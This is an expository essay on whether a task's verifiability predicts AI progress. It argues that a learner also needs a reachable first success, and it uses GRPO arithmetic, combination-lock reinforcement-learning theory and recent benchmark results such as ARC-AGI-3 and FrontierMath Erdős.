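# Verifiable Tasks and the Need for a First Success

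## The claim about verifiable tasks and what a check can teach

In machine learning, a verifiable task is one whose results a computer can check without human judgment. For example, a computer can run tests on a program or compare the answer to a sum with an answer key. The automatic procedure that checks the results is called the verifier, or the check. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, heavily on such tasks because a model can make thousands of attempts and a verifier can mark every one. An attempt here means one complete try, from the statement of the problem to a finished answer.

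Language models have advanced quickly in mathematics and programming, where checks are plentiful. Some researchers predict from this pattern that the easier a task is to check, the sooner AI will learn it, a claim known as the verifiability thesis. One objection is that a check can only grade the attempts a learner makes. A learner that fails every time gets the same grade every time and has almost nothing to learn from. If the objection holds, the thesis needs a second condition, which is that the learner must be able to achieve a first success, meaning a first attempt that passes the check.

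### Wei's law and Karpathy's predictor

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the thesis its best-known wording in July 2025, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts from tasks that take far longer to solve than to check. Solving a Sudoku takes many trials, but checking a filled grid is trivial. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but a layperson can quickly find out whether it works. Other tasks don't have this advantage. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence that researchers would need years to test. Preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases can make a tedious check quick.

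Wei's "verifier's law" then states that the ease of training an AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both "possible to solve and easy to verify". He breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: the verifier can check many solutions at once.
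4. Low noise: the marks track the real quality of the solutions closely.
5. Continuous reward: the verifier can rank solutions by how good they are.

The fourth property is easy to underrate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the training score held steady at 0.50 while the model's true accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack the fifth property because they only mark a solution as pass or fail, and he suggests averaging the marks over many examples to get a graded score. He thinks the law holds because a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps with a lot of signal in each. He expected AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

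Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related claim that November in *Verifiability*. He argues that someone forecasting in the 1980s which jobs computers would change should have asked whether a programmer could write the job down as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Today a developer can instead specify an objective and let an optimisation procedure search for a neural network that meets it, so Karpathy calls verifiability the "new most predictive feature" of a task. A task is verifiable to the extent that an AI can practise it, which requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can always begin), efficient (many attempts can be made) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each attempt). Without these conditions, progress has to come from imitation or from skills that happen to carry over from other tasks. Karpathy thinks this explains the "jagged"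 frontier of AI, where progress is rapid in mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle with a correct answer, and slower in creative or strategic work.

Wei's claim is stronger than Karpathy's. Karpathy offers a best single predictor, which can have exceptions. Wei claims a proportional relationship and makes a prediction about all tasks of a certain kind, though his phrase "possible to solve" leaves it debatable which tasks those are. Neither list of properties includes the learner's chance of success.

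### Two padlocks

A combination is checked the same way on a padlock with four digit wheels as on one with twenty, by pulling the shackle. The result is immediate and undisputed, and a workshop could make a thousand copies of either lock to try a thousand combinations at once. Both locks meet all three of Karpathy's conditions and four of Wei's five properties. They lack only continuous reward, since a lock with nineteen digits right stays shut just as it does with none right. Wei's averaging would not change this when every attempt fails, because the average would still be zero.

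A combination lock with four wheels has 10,000 combinations, and trying them all at one per second takes under three hours. With twenty wheels there are 10<sup>20</sup>, which would take about three trillion years at the same rate. Real puzzles can have a similar gap between checking and solving. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives Sudoku and 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions) as tasks whose solving time grows exponentially with size, while the time to check a solution grows much more slowly.

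Blind guessing is the worst case. A thief who knows that the owner likes to use family birthdays may open the same twenty-wheel lock in an afternoon, even though the check hasn't changed. Any argument about first successes therefore has to account for what the learner knows at the start.

### How a model learns from marks

A language model writes text one piece at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same problem can yield different attempts. In reinforcement learning, the verifier scores the model's attempts, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest scheme, each attempt receives a binary reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 otherwise.

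A model's prior is what it brings to the task before this training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, explain the idea with a game-playing agent that has opened locked chests with a key thousands of times. When the key fails, the agent will usually try it again, even if the lock has changed and a nearby hammer is now the right tool. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million such games, which let them control how often the games showed the correct switch to the hammer after the key had failed twice. The rate ranged from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. A model trained at the rare end of that range can use the hammer well but rarely picks it up at the right moment.

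The chance that a single attempt passes the check, *p*, depends on both the model and the problem. It can be small without being zero, so researchers also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a single problem with independent attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way of estimating it. They drew 200 attempts per problem, counted the successes, and calculated the share of all possible selections of *k* attempts that contained at least one success.

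The model Codex wrote short programs that had to pass tests. On three example problems, its single-attempt success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At the lowest rate, the formula gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. On all 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

### One training step, with and without a success

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, uses these marks to adjust the model by comparing a group of attempts at the same problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives 8 or 16 as the conventional number of attempts. GRPO subtracts the group's mean mark from each attempt's mark, and the difference sets how strongly the optimiser pushes the model towards or away from that attempt in future.

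Suppose one of eight attempts passes. The mean is 1/8. The success is 1 − 1/8 = 7/8 above the mean, and each of the seven failures is 1/8 below it. The optimiser pushes the model toward the successful attempt with weight 7/8 and away from each failure with weight 1/8.

Suppose all eight attempts fail. Every score is 0, so the mean is 0 and every difference from the mean is 0. The optimiser multiplies each adjustment by zero, so the comparison doesn't change the model. Scoring failures as −1 would not help, because the mean would then also be −1. Eight successes also leave the model unchanged, but in that case it has little left to learn from the task.

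Standard GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This changes the size of the steps, but there is still no step when all the scores in a group are the same. Bay and Yearick proved that, with this division, the step taken on a problem with *k* successes among *G* attempts is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G* times the contrast between the model's successful and failed attempts. For eight attempts, that multiplier is 0 with no successes and reaches its maximum of 0.5 with four, and a single success raises it to 0.33, about two thirds of the maximum.

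Blank groups are common in practice. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculated that a group of eight has uniform marks 43% of the time when *p* is 0.1, and 66% of the time when it is 0.05. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four while training a model on grade-school mathematics. Every attempt failed in 54.75% of the groups, and every attempt passed in another 14.5%. Training can still work with many blank groups, because the mixed groups still change the model, and what it learns on one problem may help on the next. Training runs into trouble where mixed groups hardly ever occur, a region that *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the "dead zone". At a success probability of exactly zero, no amount of sampling yields a signal.

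The exact zero, however, comes from comparing binary marks with the group's own mean, and other scoring methods avoid it. Mehta and colleagues gave failed attempts partial credit for how close they came, so that meeting 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25. Nie and colleagues kept the binary check but dropped the group mean, counting every success as +1 and every failure as −1. A group with only failures then pushes the model away from every answer in the group. With groups of four, this rule raised a model's accuracy from 25.5% to 73.8%, while comparison with the mean raised it only to 28.4%. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller, at 85.8% against 81.7%.

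That is a large gain from a small change, and it shows that failures can sometimes teach a model something. It helps less with the twenty-wheel lock, because steering away from one wrong combination leaves nearly 10<sup>20</sup> others, with no hint about which to try. In Nie and colleagues' derivation, the average push from all-failure groups depends on how much *p* changes when the parameters change, and for a model that almost never succeeds, that change is also tiny. They found the largest gains in moderately weak models above a minimal level of capability.

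### How long a first success takes

If each attempt passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success is 1/*p*. To see why, call that number *E*. The learner always spends one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and is back where it began, so *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. The independence assumption suits a model stuck in all-failure groups rather well, because GRPO leaves such a model unchanged and *p* stays where it was. (A guesser who crosses off each failed combination does better, but only by a factor of about two.)

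The table also gives the chance that a group of eight attempts contains any success. For small *p*, this is roughly eight times *p*, in line with the approximation in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The table also includes the average information in a single pass-or-fail mark, which peaks at one bit when half of all attempts succeed. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) identifies this success rate as the most informative for a binary check.

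| Chance of success per attempt | Expected attempts to first success | Chance of a success in a group of 8 | Information per mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 57% | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.0015 bits |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000,000,000 | 8 in a billion | 0.00000003 bits |

The last column applies to any training rule, because no rule can extract more information from a mark than the mark contains. A learner that nearly always fails gets almost no information from one more failure.

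Mehta and colleagues' run, on a model with a trillion parameters, made about 13,800 attempts across 1,700 tasks. If each attempt had a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, the whole run would have produced one or two successes on average. At one in a billion, it would almost certainly have produced none. Even 10,000 attempts at 1 in 10,000 have about a 37% chance of producing no success. One success is usually not enough, either. In the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a training run had an even chance of learning the hammer trick only when the expected number of groups containing a win with the hammer was about 35.

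People agree on this arithmetic but draw three different conclusions from it. One view is that verifiability is enough, because any task worth calling solvable has a first success within reach. Another treats reachability, meaning how likely a given learner is to produce successes with a given search method and budget, as a separate condition that a task can fail however good its check is. The third holds that prior knowledge is the real predictor. The disagreement depends on whether anyone can measure reachability before training, whether designers can supply a first success when chance would not, and whether the amended thesis still predicts anything.

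## The case that verifiability is enough

Defenders of Wei's law can accept the example of the twenty-wheel lock because it doesn't contradict the law. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei predicts success only on tasks that are "possible to solve", and no realistic search opens that lock.

"Possible" can mean two things here, though. The lock has a combination, so a solution exists, but no learner has three trillion years to find it. Wei needs the practical meaning to escape the counterexample. On that reading, the law already contains a condition about what a learner can reach, and his critics are only asking him to write it down. (It may also be circular, if the only proof that a task is possible is that someone has solved it.)

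Wei can also point to continuous reward. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that solves problems by guessing, checking and improving its guesses. One problem is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. A clumsy arrangement in a very large hexagon is easy to produce and already has a score, and a slightly tighter one has a better score, so the system never has to wait for a first success. Wei's forecast for the next few years covers only problems with all five of his properties, which excludes a padlock because it lacks continuous reward.

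His law is broader than his forecast because it covers every solvable task that is easy to verify, with or without continuous reward. But he explains the law by saying that networks learn most from training steps with a lot of signal, and this explanation assumes that some attempts succeed.

Karpathy's version is easier to defend. In *Verifiability* he asks how far an AI can "practice" a task, and practice normally means doing something that sometimes goes right. A beginner at darts sometimes hits the board and can see where the misses land, while someone guessing the combination of a twenty-wheel lock almost never succeeds and can't tell how close a wrong guess was. The everyday meaning of "practice" therefore adds to his three conditions the requirement that some attempts succeed. Verifiability could also be the best predictor for real jobs even if it fails on padlocks, if few real jobs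 resemble them.

### Averaging over many problems

Averaging pass-or-fail marks over many problems, as Wei suggests, gives a graded score that ranks versions of a model, so one that passes 31 of 100 problems is ahead of one that passes 30. But it doesn't rank different solutions to a single problem, which is how Wei defines continuous reward. If the model fails a problem every time, the average can't show which attempt came closest.

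The average also stays at zero until the model solves a problem. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving each of 100 problems. If it tries each problem once, its chance of solving at least one is about 1 in 10,000, so its average is almost certainly zero.

Now suppose the 100 problems come in ten batches of ten. The model solves problems in the easiest batch half of the time, and its success rate falls tenfold with each later batch, down to one in two billion. Its expected average score is about 5.6%. If mastering one batch raises its success rate on all the later ones tenfold, it can learn the whole set one batch at a time. The check is equally good in both cases, and only the spread of difficulty differs.

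The mathematics of training gives the same result. If the success chances on *N* problems are *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, the expected average success rate is (*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>N</sub>)/*N*. For a single problem, the parameter change that raises *p* fastest equals *p* times the average change that would make the passing attempts more likely. A problem with *p* = 0 therefore adds nothing to the training step, and one with *p* at one in a million adds almost nothing, so the problems the model already solves some of the time determine the direction of training.

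Some benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, range from easy to hard by design. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games in which the first level is an easy tutorial. A player who acts at random wins the first level of one game 1 time in 355. Later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far, and the designers required that a million steps of random play not solve them.

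### Games with an opponent

Board games are a favourite example of what AI can do when there is a clear way to check results, and getting a first success is hardly a problem in them. In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself and learns from the results. Unless the game is a draw, one side wins, so even two programs that move at random can produce a success and a failure to compare it with. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, starting from random moves.

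Two equal players each win half of their decisive games, and a pass-or-fail check is most informative at that success rate. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the rate stays near one half throughout training. A beginner who played only against a world champion would lose every game and be in much the same position as the thief with the padlock. Draws weaken the effect because both players get the same mark. Go players usually prevent draws by giving White bonus points that include a half point.

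Self-play depends on a contest in which one side succeeds when the other fails. If two thieves race to open the same twenty-wheel lock, both fail and nobody wins the race. The same is true of two programs that try to prove the same conjecture. A judge could name whichever thief came closer as the winner, but would need a way to measure closeness, and the shackle shows only whether the lock is open. The success of game-playing programs is therefore good evidence for the thesis in domains where the rules guarantee a winner, but we can infer little from it about proofs, where everyone can fail.

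### ARC-AGI-3

For tasks without an opponent, the best evidence comes from recent benchmarks. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action per turn. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The software detects when the player has completed a level, and the score depends on how many actions this took compared with a human baseline. A model that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 scores (10/100)<sup>2</sup>, or 1%, for that level. The official leaderboard uses 55 unpublished games.

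When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

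ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. With this harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning effort, and at the highest effort it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels.

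OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much memory matters. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the easier public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. The same model scored 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and its history condensed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as fair, provided companies clearly state the settings and the cost.

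### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems have known answers, and the hardest can take a specialist several days to solve. A model submits a short program that outputs its answer, and gets 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

The best score on Tier 4 was 6.25% on the day Epoch announced it in July 2025, according to Manifold's forecasting page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that all models together had solved only nine problems, 19% of the set. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record to 38%. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. This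 access doesn't seem to explain the score, because GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch had withheld from OpenAI.

Epoch AI revised the set in June 2026. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, which left 43. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on the revised set. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, gives GPT-6.1 Sol 100% in a run that Epoch started on 29 September.

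The revision affected 19 of the original 50 problems, which makes the later scores hard to compare with the earlier ones. If the faults in all 19 had caused the checker to reject correct answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old set. The real effect was probably smaller, but some of the rise after June may come from a better check.

### Open problems from Erdős

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a harder test because nobody knew the answers when Epoch created it. It contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them in August 2026 from 652 that were still open. He looked for problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human produced it.

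The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check line by line. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, an offline library of mathematics papers and no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, so their average scores don't show which of the four came closest.

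Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The table combines Adamczewski and Bloom's results from the main run and the extra attempts.

| Erdős problem | Subject | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
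| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Trees inside dense graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Various | Still open after these attempts | 0 of 172 | None |

The count has risen since. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. That figure includes every solution anyone has found, with or without AI, so it isn't a score for any model. Many came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month.

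### Two readings of the record

Defenders of the thesis point to the speed of progress. The best ARC-AGI-3 score under the standard set-up rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. On Tier 4, scores rose from 6.25% to 100% in under fifteen months. Astra disproved Erdős Problem 1, which dates from 1931, within weeks of Epoch setting up the test.

Defenders can also explain how a check brings this about. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that models beat the two earlier ARC benchmarks partly because the tasks were so easy to check. A developer can ask a model to invent similar tasks, attempt them, verify the results and train on the successes, and can repeat this millions of times. As evidence, the paper cites a test in which Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The test shows that the model was familiar with ARC data, but not whether Google trained on it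 deliberately. This kind of training works only if the model solves some of the invented tasks.

Better tools also keep widening the range of tasks that can be checked. Earlier benchmarks of open problems were limited to questions whose answer is an object that a computer can test, such as a particular graph. Lean can check proofs, so Adamczewski and Bloom can include general statements that need one. Wei recommends this kind of advance preparation.

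Critics can answer that scores rose while the check stayed much the same, so something else must have determined when the benchmark was solved. ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series, has had an automatic check since 2019. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of its hidden tasks, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* credits the change to models that reason at length before they answer. According to the paper, automating a domain requires both exact feedback and a model that already covers the domain's knowledge.

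More attempts against the same check weren't enough either. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the share of FrontierMath problems that GPT-5 had solved at least once levelled off below 50% over 32 runs. All available runs of all models combined had solved 57%, and Epoch guessed that unlimited repetition would stay below 70%. On ARC-AGI-3, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another, although the model and the check were the same each time.

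A defender can fairly reply to the argument about dates that the thesis is mainly about order. At any given time, AI should do better on tasks with a good check than on tasks without one. General progress could raise scores on all tasks and still leave them higher on the checkable ones. A large difference in performance between tasks that are equally easy to check would count against the thesis.

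The Erdős results show such a difference. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and failed in all 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures, with the same proof checker throughout. Those 172 failures would be unlikely if every attempt had the same chance of success and that chance were above about 1.7%. The conjectures differ in how hard it is to write a known argument in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. Astra may therefore have failed on some conjectures because the argument was hard to write in Lean. Astra also wasn't training on these problems, so the results bear on which tasks AI solves first and less directly on how it learns. Even so, verifiability can hardly explain the order in which these conjectures are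 solved, because it barely varies among them.

Verifiability might still explain why mathematics is ahead of, say, business strategy. But benchmarks are poor evidence for that comparison because, as Wei concedes, virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have his first four properties, and a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. If researchers rarely build benchmarks that are hard to check, almost all solved benchmarks will be easy to check, whether or not that made them easier to solve.

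Adamczewski and Bloom describe one exception, a project called First Proof, in which expert referees grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Its organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and the referees passed at least one proof for seven of them. AI systems did far better on these proofs, which only people could grade, than on the Erdős conjectures, which had an automatic check. The First Proof problems were easier, since mathematicians had already found short proofs of them. The systems may well have learned their mathematics from checkable problems, but difficulty mattered more here than whether a check was available during the test.

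Benchmark designers select for difficulty as well. The ARC Prize Foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten human testers could finish it, and mathematicians had already worked out the answers to FrontierMath's problems. Bloom set no upper limit on difficulty when he chose the Erdős problems, and his set has the most left to solve. It is also the newest of the three, so the remaining 51 may still be solved quickly.

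## The case for a separate condition: combination locks and blind search

The Erdős conjectures differ in too many ways to show what makes some of them harder for AI than others. Reinforcement learning theorists have a model task, called the combination lock, in which the check stays fixed and only the chance of a first success varies.

### One correct sequence

A combination lock has *H* steps, and at each step the learner picks one of *A* actions. Exactly one sequence of *H* actions earns a reward of 1, which arrives at the end, and every other sequence earns 0. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, describe a version with two actions as a chain of states, where a state is the situation the learner is in. The right action moves the learner one state along the chain, and the wrong one moves it to a dead end, where it stays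 until the attempt is over.

A learner that picks at random is right with probability 1/*A* at each step. The picks are independent, so it gets all *H* of them right with probability *A*<sup>−H</sup> and needs *A*<sup>H</sup> attempts on average to reach its first success. The padlock with twenty wheels has *A* = 10 and *H* = 20. With only two actions, the figures are as follows.

| Steps (*H*) | Chance of success per random attempt | Expected time at one attempt per second | Expected time at a million attempts per second |
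|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 17 minutes | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 12 days | 1 second |
| 50 | 1 in 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 36 million years | 36 years |

Speed and scale are two of Wei's five properties, but they help surprisingly little here. Making the check a million times faster, or running a million copies of it, lets blind search handle about twenty more steps, because 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million. Another millionfold improvement adds another twenty.

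### Habits with occasional random moves

Practical learners rarely choose everything at random. Many use the ε-greedy rule: with a small probability ε, take a random action, and otherwise take the action with the best record so far. Foster and Rakhlin judge such rules by their regret, the total reward a learner loses over *T* attempts by not acting in the best way from the start. When each attempt consists of a single choice, ε-greedy does fairly well, with regret that grows in proportion to *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, compared with √*T* for better methods. On the lock, however, it needs on the order of 2<sup>H</sup> attempts to make any progress.

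Before the first success, every action has the same record, zero. If the learner breaks ties at random, it guesses blindly. If it breaks them by habit, such as always preferring the first action on the list, it can do much worse. Take a lock with 20 steps, ε = 0.1, and a habit that is wrong at ten of the steps. To succeed, the learner has to depart from its habit at exactly those ten steps, with probability 0.05 each, and keep to it at the other ten, with probability 0.95 each. Its chance of success is about 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, which is sixteen million times lower than if it tossed a coin at every step. In *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, Liu and Brunskill (2018) similarly argue that greedy actions in locks keep undoing useful exploration, so ε-greedy is no better than random exploration and probably worse.

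A learner whose habit happens to be wrong at only two of the twenty steps succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. But any fixed way of choosing sequences has an average chance of exactly 1 in 2<sup>20</sup> against a randomly set lock, because its probabilities over the 2<sup>20</sup> possible combinations add up to 1. Unless the learner has some reason to expect certain combinations more than the rest, a better chance on some is offset by a worse chance on others.

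*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) restates a theorem that Koenig and Simmons published in 1993. In some tasks, ε-greedy with all its estimates starting at zero needs a number of attempts exponential in *H* to get within half a point of the best possible reward. The same holds for any method that chooses uniformly while all its estimates are zero.

### A learner that keeps a map

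Now suppose the states are visible, meaning the learner can tell which state it is in and recognise a state it has visited before. It can then keep a map. It follows the actions it has found to be right, tries a new one at the first state where it has not yet found the right action, and rules that action out if it leads to the dead end.

Each failed attempt now rules out one wrong action for good. There are *A* − 1 wrong actions at each of the *H* steps, so the learner opens the lock after at most *H*(*A* − 1) failures. With two actions and 50 steps, it needs at most 51 attempts, and 26 on average, while the blind guesser needs about 10<sup>15</sup>. A thief who could feel each wheel of the twenty-wheel padlock click into place would need at most 181 tries.

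The simple map works because every action on the lock always has the same effect. Foster and Rakhlin give a more general method, UCB-VI, for tasks in which the same action can have different effects on different occasions. The learner counts how often it has tried each action in each state and adds a bonus to the estimated value of that action. The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* tries. The learner then plans backwards from the last step as if the bonuses were real rewards, so an untried action far along the chain already makes the path towards it attractive at the start. (For simplicity, their analysis lets the learner know in advance which states carry rewards, so that it only has to find out how to get there.)

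They prove that the regret is at most of the order of *HS*√(*AT*), times a logarithmic factor, where *S* is the number of states. A lock with 50 steps has 52 states. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the average loss per attempt falls below half a point after about 4*H*<sup>2</sup>*S*<sup>2</sup>*A* attempts, or 54 million. That is far more than 51 because the guarantee covers every task of this size, but blind guessing needs twenty million times as many. The bound is also polynomial, so doubling the lock's length raises the figure about sixteenfold, whereas it squares the number of attempts that blind guessing needs.

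The combination and the check are the same for both learners, so any statement of how reachable the lock is has to refer to both the lock and the search method. A theme of Foster and Rakhlin's book is that how hard an interactive problem is cannot be separated from how to solve it.

The map also weakens the objection to the verifiability thesis in one respect. This learner makes steady progress before it first passes the check, because it sees where each attempt went wrong. The need for a first success applies in full only to a learner that learns from the marks alone.

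Language models in training are closer to the blind guesser. Basic GRPO uses only an attempt's final mark and ignores the steps that led to it. It is a policy-gradient method, and Foster and Rakhlin note that the known guarantees for these methods assume data that already cover the relevant states. Counting visits would also be awkward for a language model, because its state is all the text so far, and two long attempts almost never pass through exactly the same text. The learner would first need a way to group texts that amount to the same position.

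### Shorter locks and guides

A blind learner can also succeed if somebody arranges the task differently. An appendix to *TorsionNet* (Gogineni, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the shapes of molecules, considers a series of *T* locks, of lengths 1 to *T*, in which the right action at any state is the same in every lock that contains it. Random search on the longest lock needs on the order of 2<sup>T</sup> samples. A learner that solves the locks in order of length, and carries over what it has learned, has little left to discover each time. With *A* actions, it needs at most on the order of *AT*<sup>3</sup> steps in total, up to logarithmic factors. For two actions and a longest lock of 50 steps, *AT*<sup>3</sup> is 250,000. *TorsionNet* adds that no search method could do better than the order of *AT*<sup>3</sup>, so random search is good enough here when the learner starts with the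 shorter locks.

However, to make a series of shorter locks, with one wheel, two wheels and so on, that share the first digits of a twenty-wheel combination, a locksmith needs to know that combination. He could then give it to the thief directly, without making the shorter locks. The method is useful when the series of tasks exists without anyone having solved the last one.

Gogineni and colleagues study chain-like molecules that can twist at several bonds, with six angles allowed per bond. A molecule with ten such bonds has 6<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 million, arrangements. If the best arrangement of each molecule contains the best arrangement of the next smaller one, a learner that starts with the smallest and works up has roughly six options to try per molecule, about 60 in all. When they trained a model on ten molecules in this order, its results on the largest one improved steadily during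 training. The problem is not a pure combination lock, because energy calculations give every arrangement a graded score. The result also doesn't settle whether designers can find such a series for language models.

Uchendu and colleagues instead use a guide, an existing policy that is better than random but not good enough by itself. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the designer may have written the guide by hand or trained it on demonstrations. The guide acts for the first part of each attempt, and then the learner takes over. At first the learner has to learn only the last step. Once it does well enough, the handover moves one step earlier, and this repeats until the learner acts from the start. Uchendu and colleagues prove that with a suitable guide, even ε-greedy needs only polynomially many samples when the states are visible.

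A suitable guide is one that reaches every state on the best route at least 1/*C* times as often as the best policy does, for some constant *C*. It may choose badly once it gets there. On the lock, a guide avoids the exponential number of attempts only if it already gets most of the steps right. A guide that is right 90% of the time at each step reaches the last of 50 steps about once in 175 attempts, so *C* is about 175. For a guide that acts at random, *C* is 2<sup>49</sup>, which makes a bound that contains *C* too large to be useful.

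Their experiments fit this. In one, a simulated robot arm earns a reward only when it lifts an object. With 20 demonstrations, a policy that imitated them succeeded 19% of the time, and a standard learning method with the same demonstrations in its memory never succeeded. With the imitating policy as its guide, that method succeeded 91% of the time. With 200 demonstrations it reached 92% with or without the guide, so the guide mattered only where successes were scarce. In a medium-sized maze, a guide trained on 1,000 recorded steps was too poor to help, and the score stayed at zero. With 100,000 recorded steps, the guided learner scored 86.7 and an unguided one with the same data scored 32.8.

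### Restarting in the middle

A reset could go further than Karpathy requires and let the learner start partway through an attempt. On a lock with visible states, this would make the problem easy, since the learner could start next to the end and work backwards. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, asks whether such resets still help when the learner cannot recognise states.

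In Li's set-up, the learner chooses a step, and the environment places it in a random state at that step. The states are spread widely enough that each comes up at least a quarter as often as it would under any policy. The learner also has a list of candidate policies that includes the best one. Even so, Li argues, there are tasks in which any deterministic learner that must output a policy from the list needs exponentially many attempts in *H*, at least 2<sup>Ω(H)</sup>, to find one close to the best.

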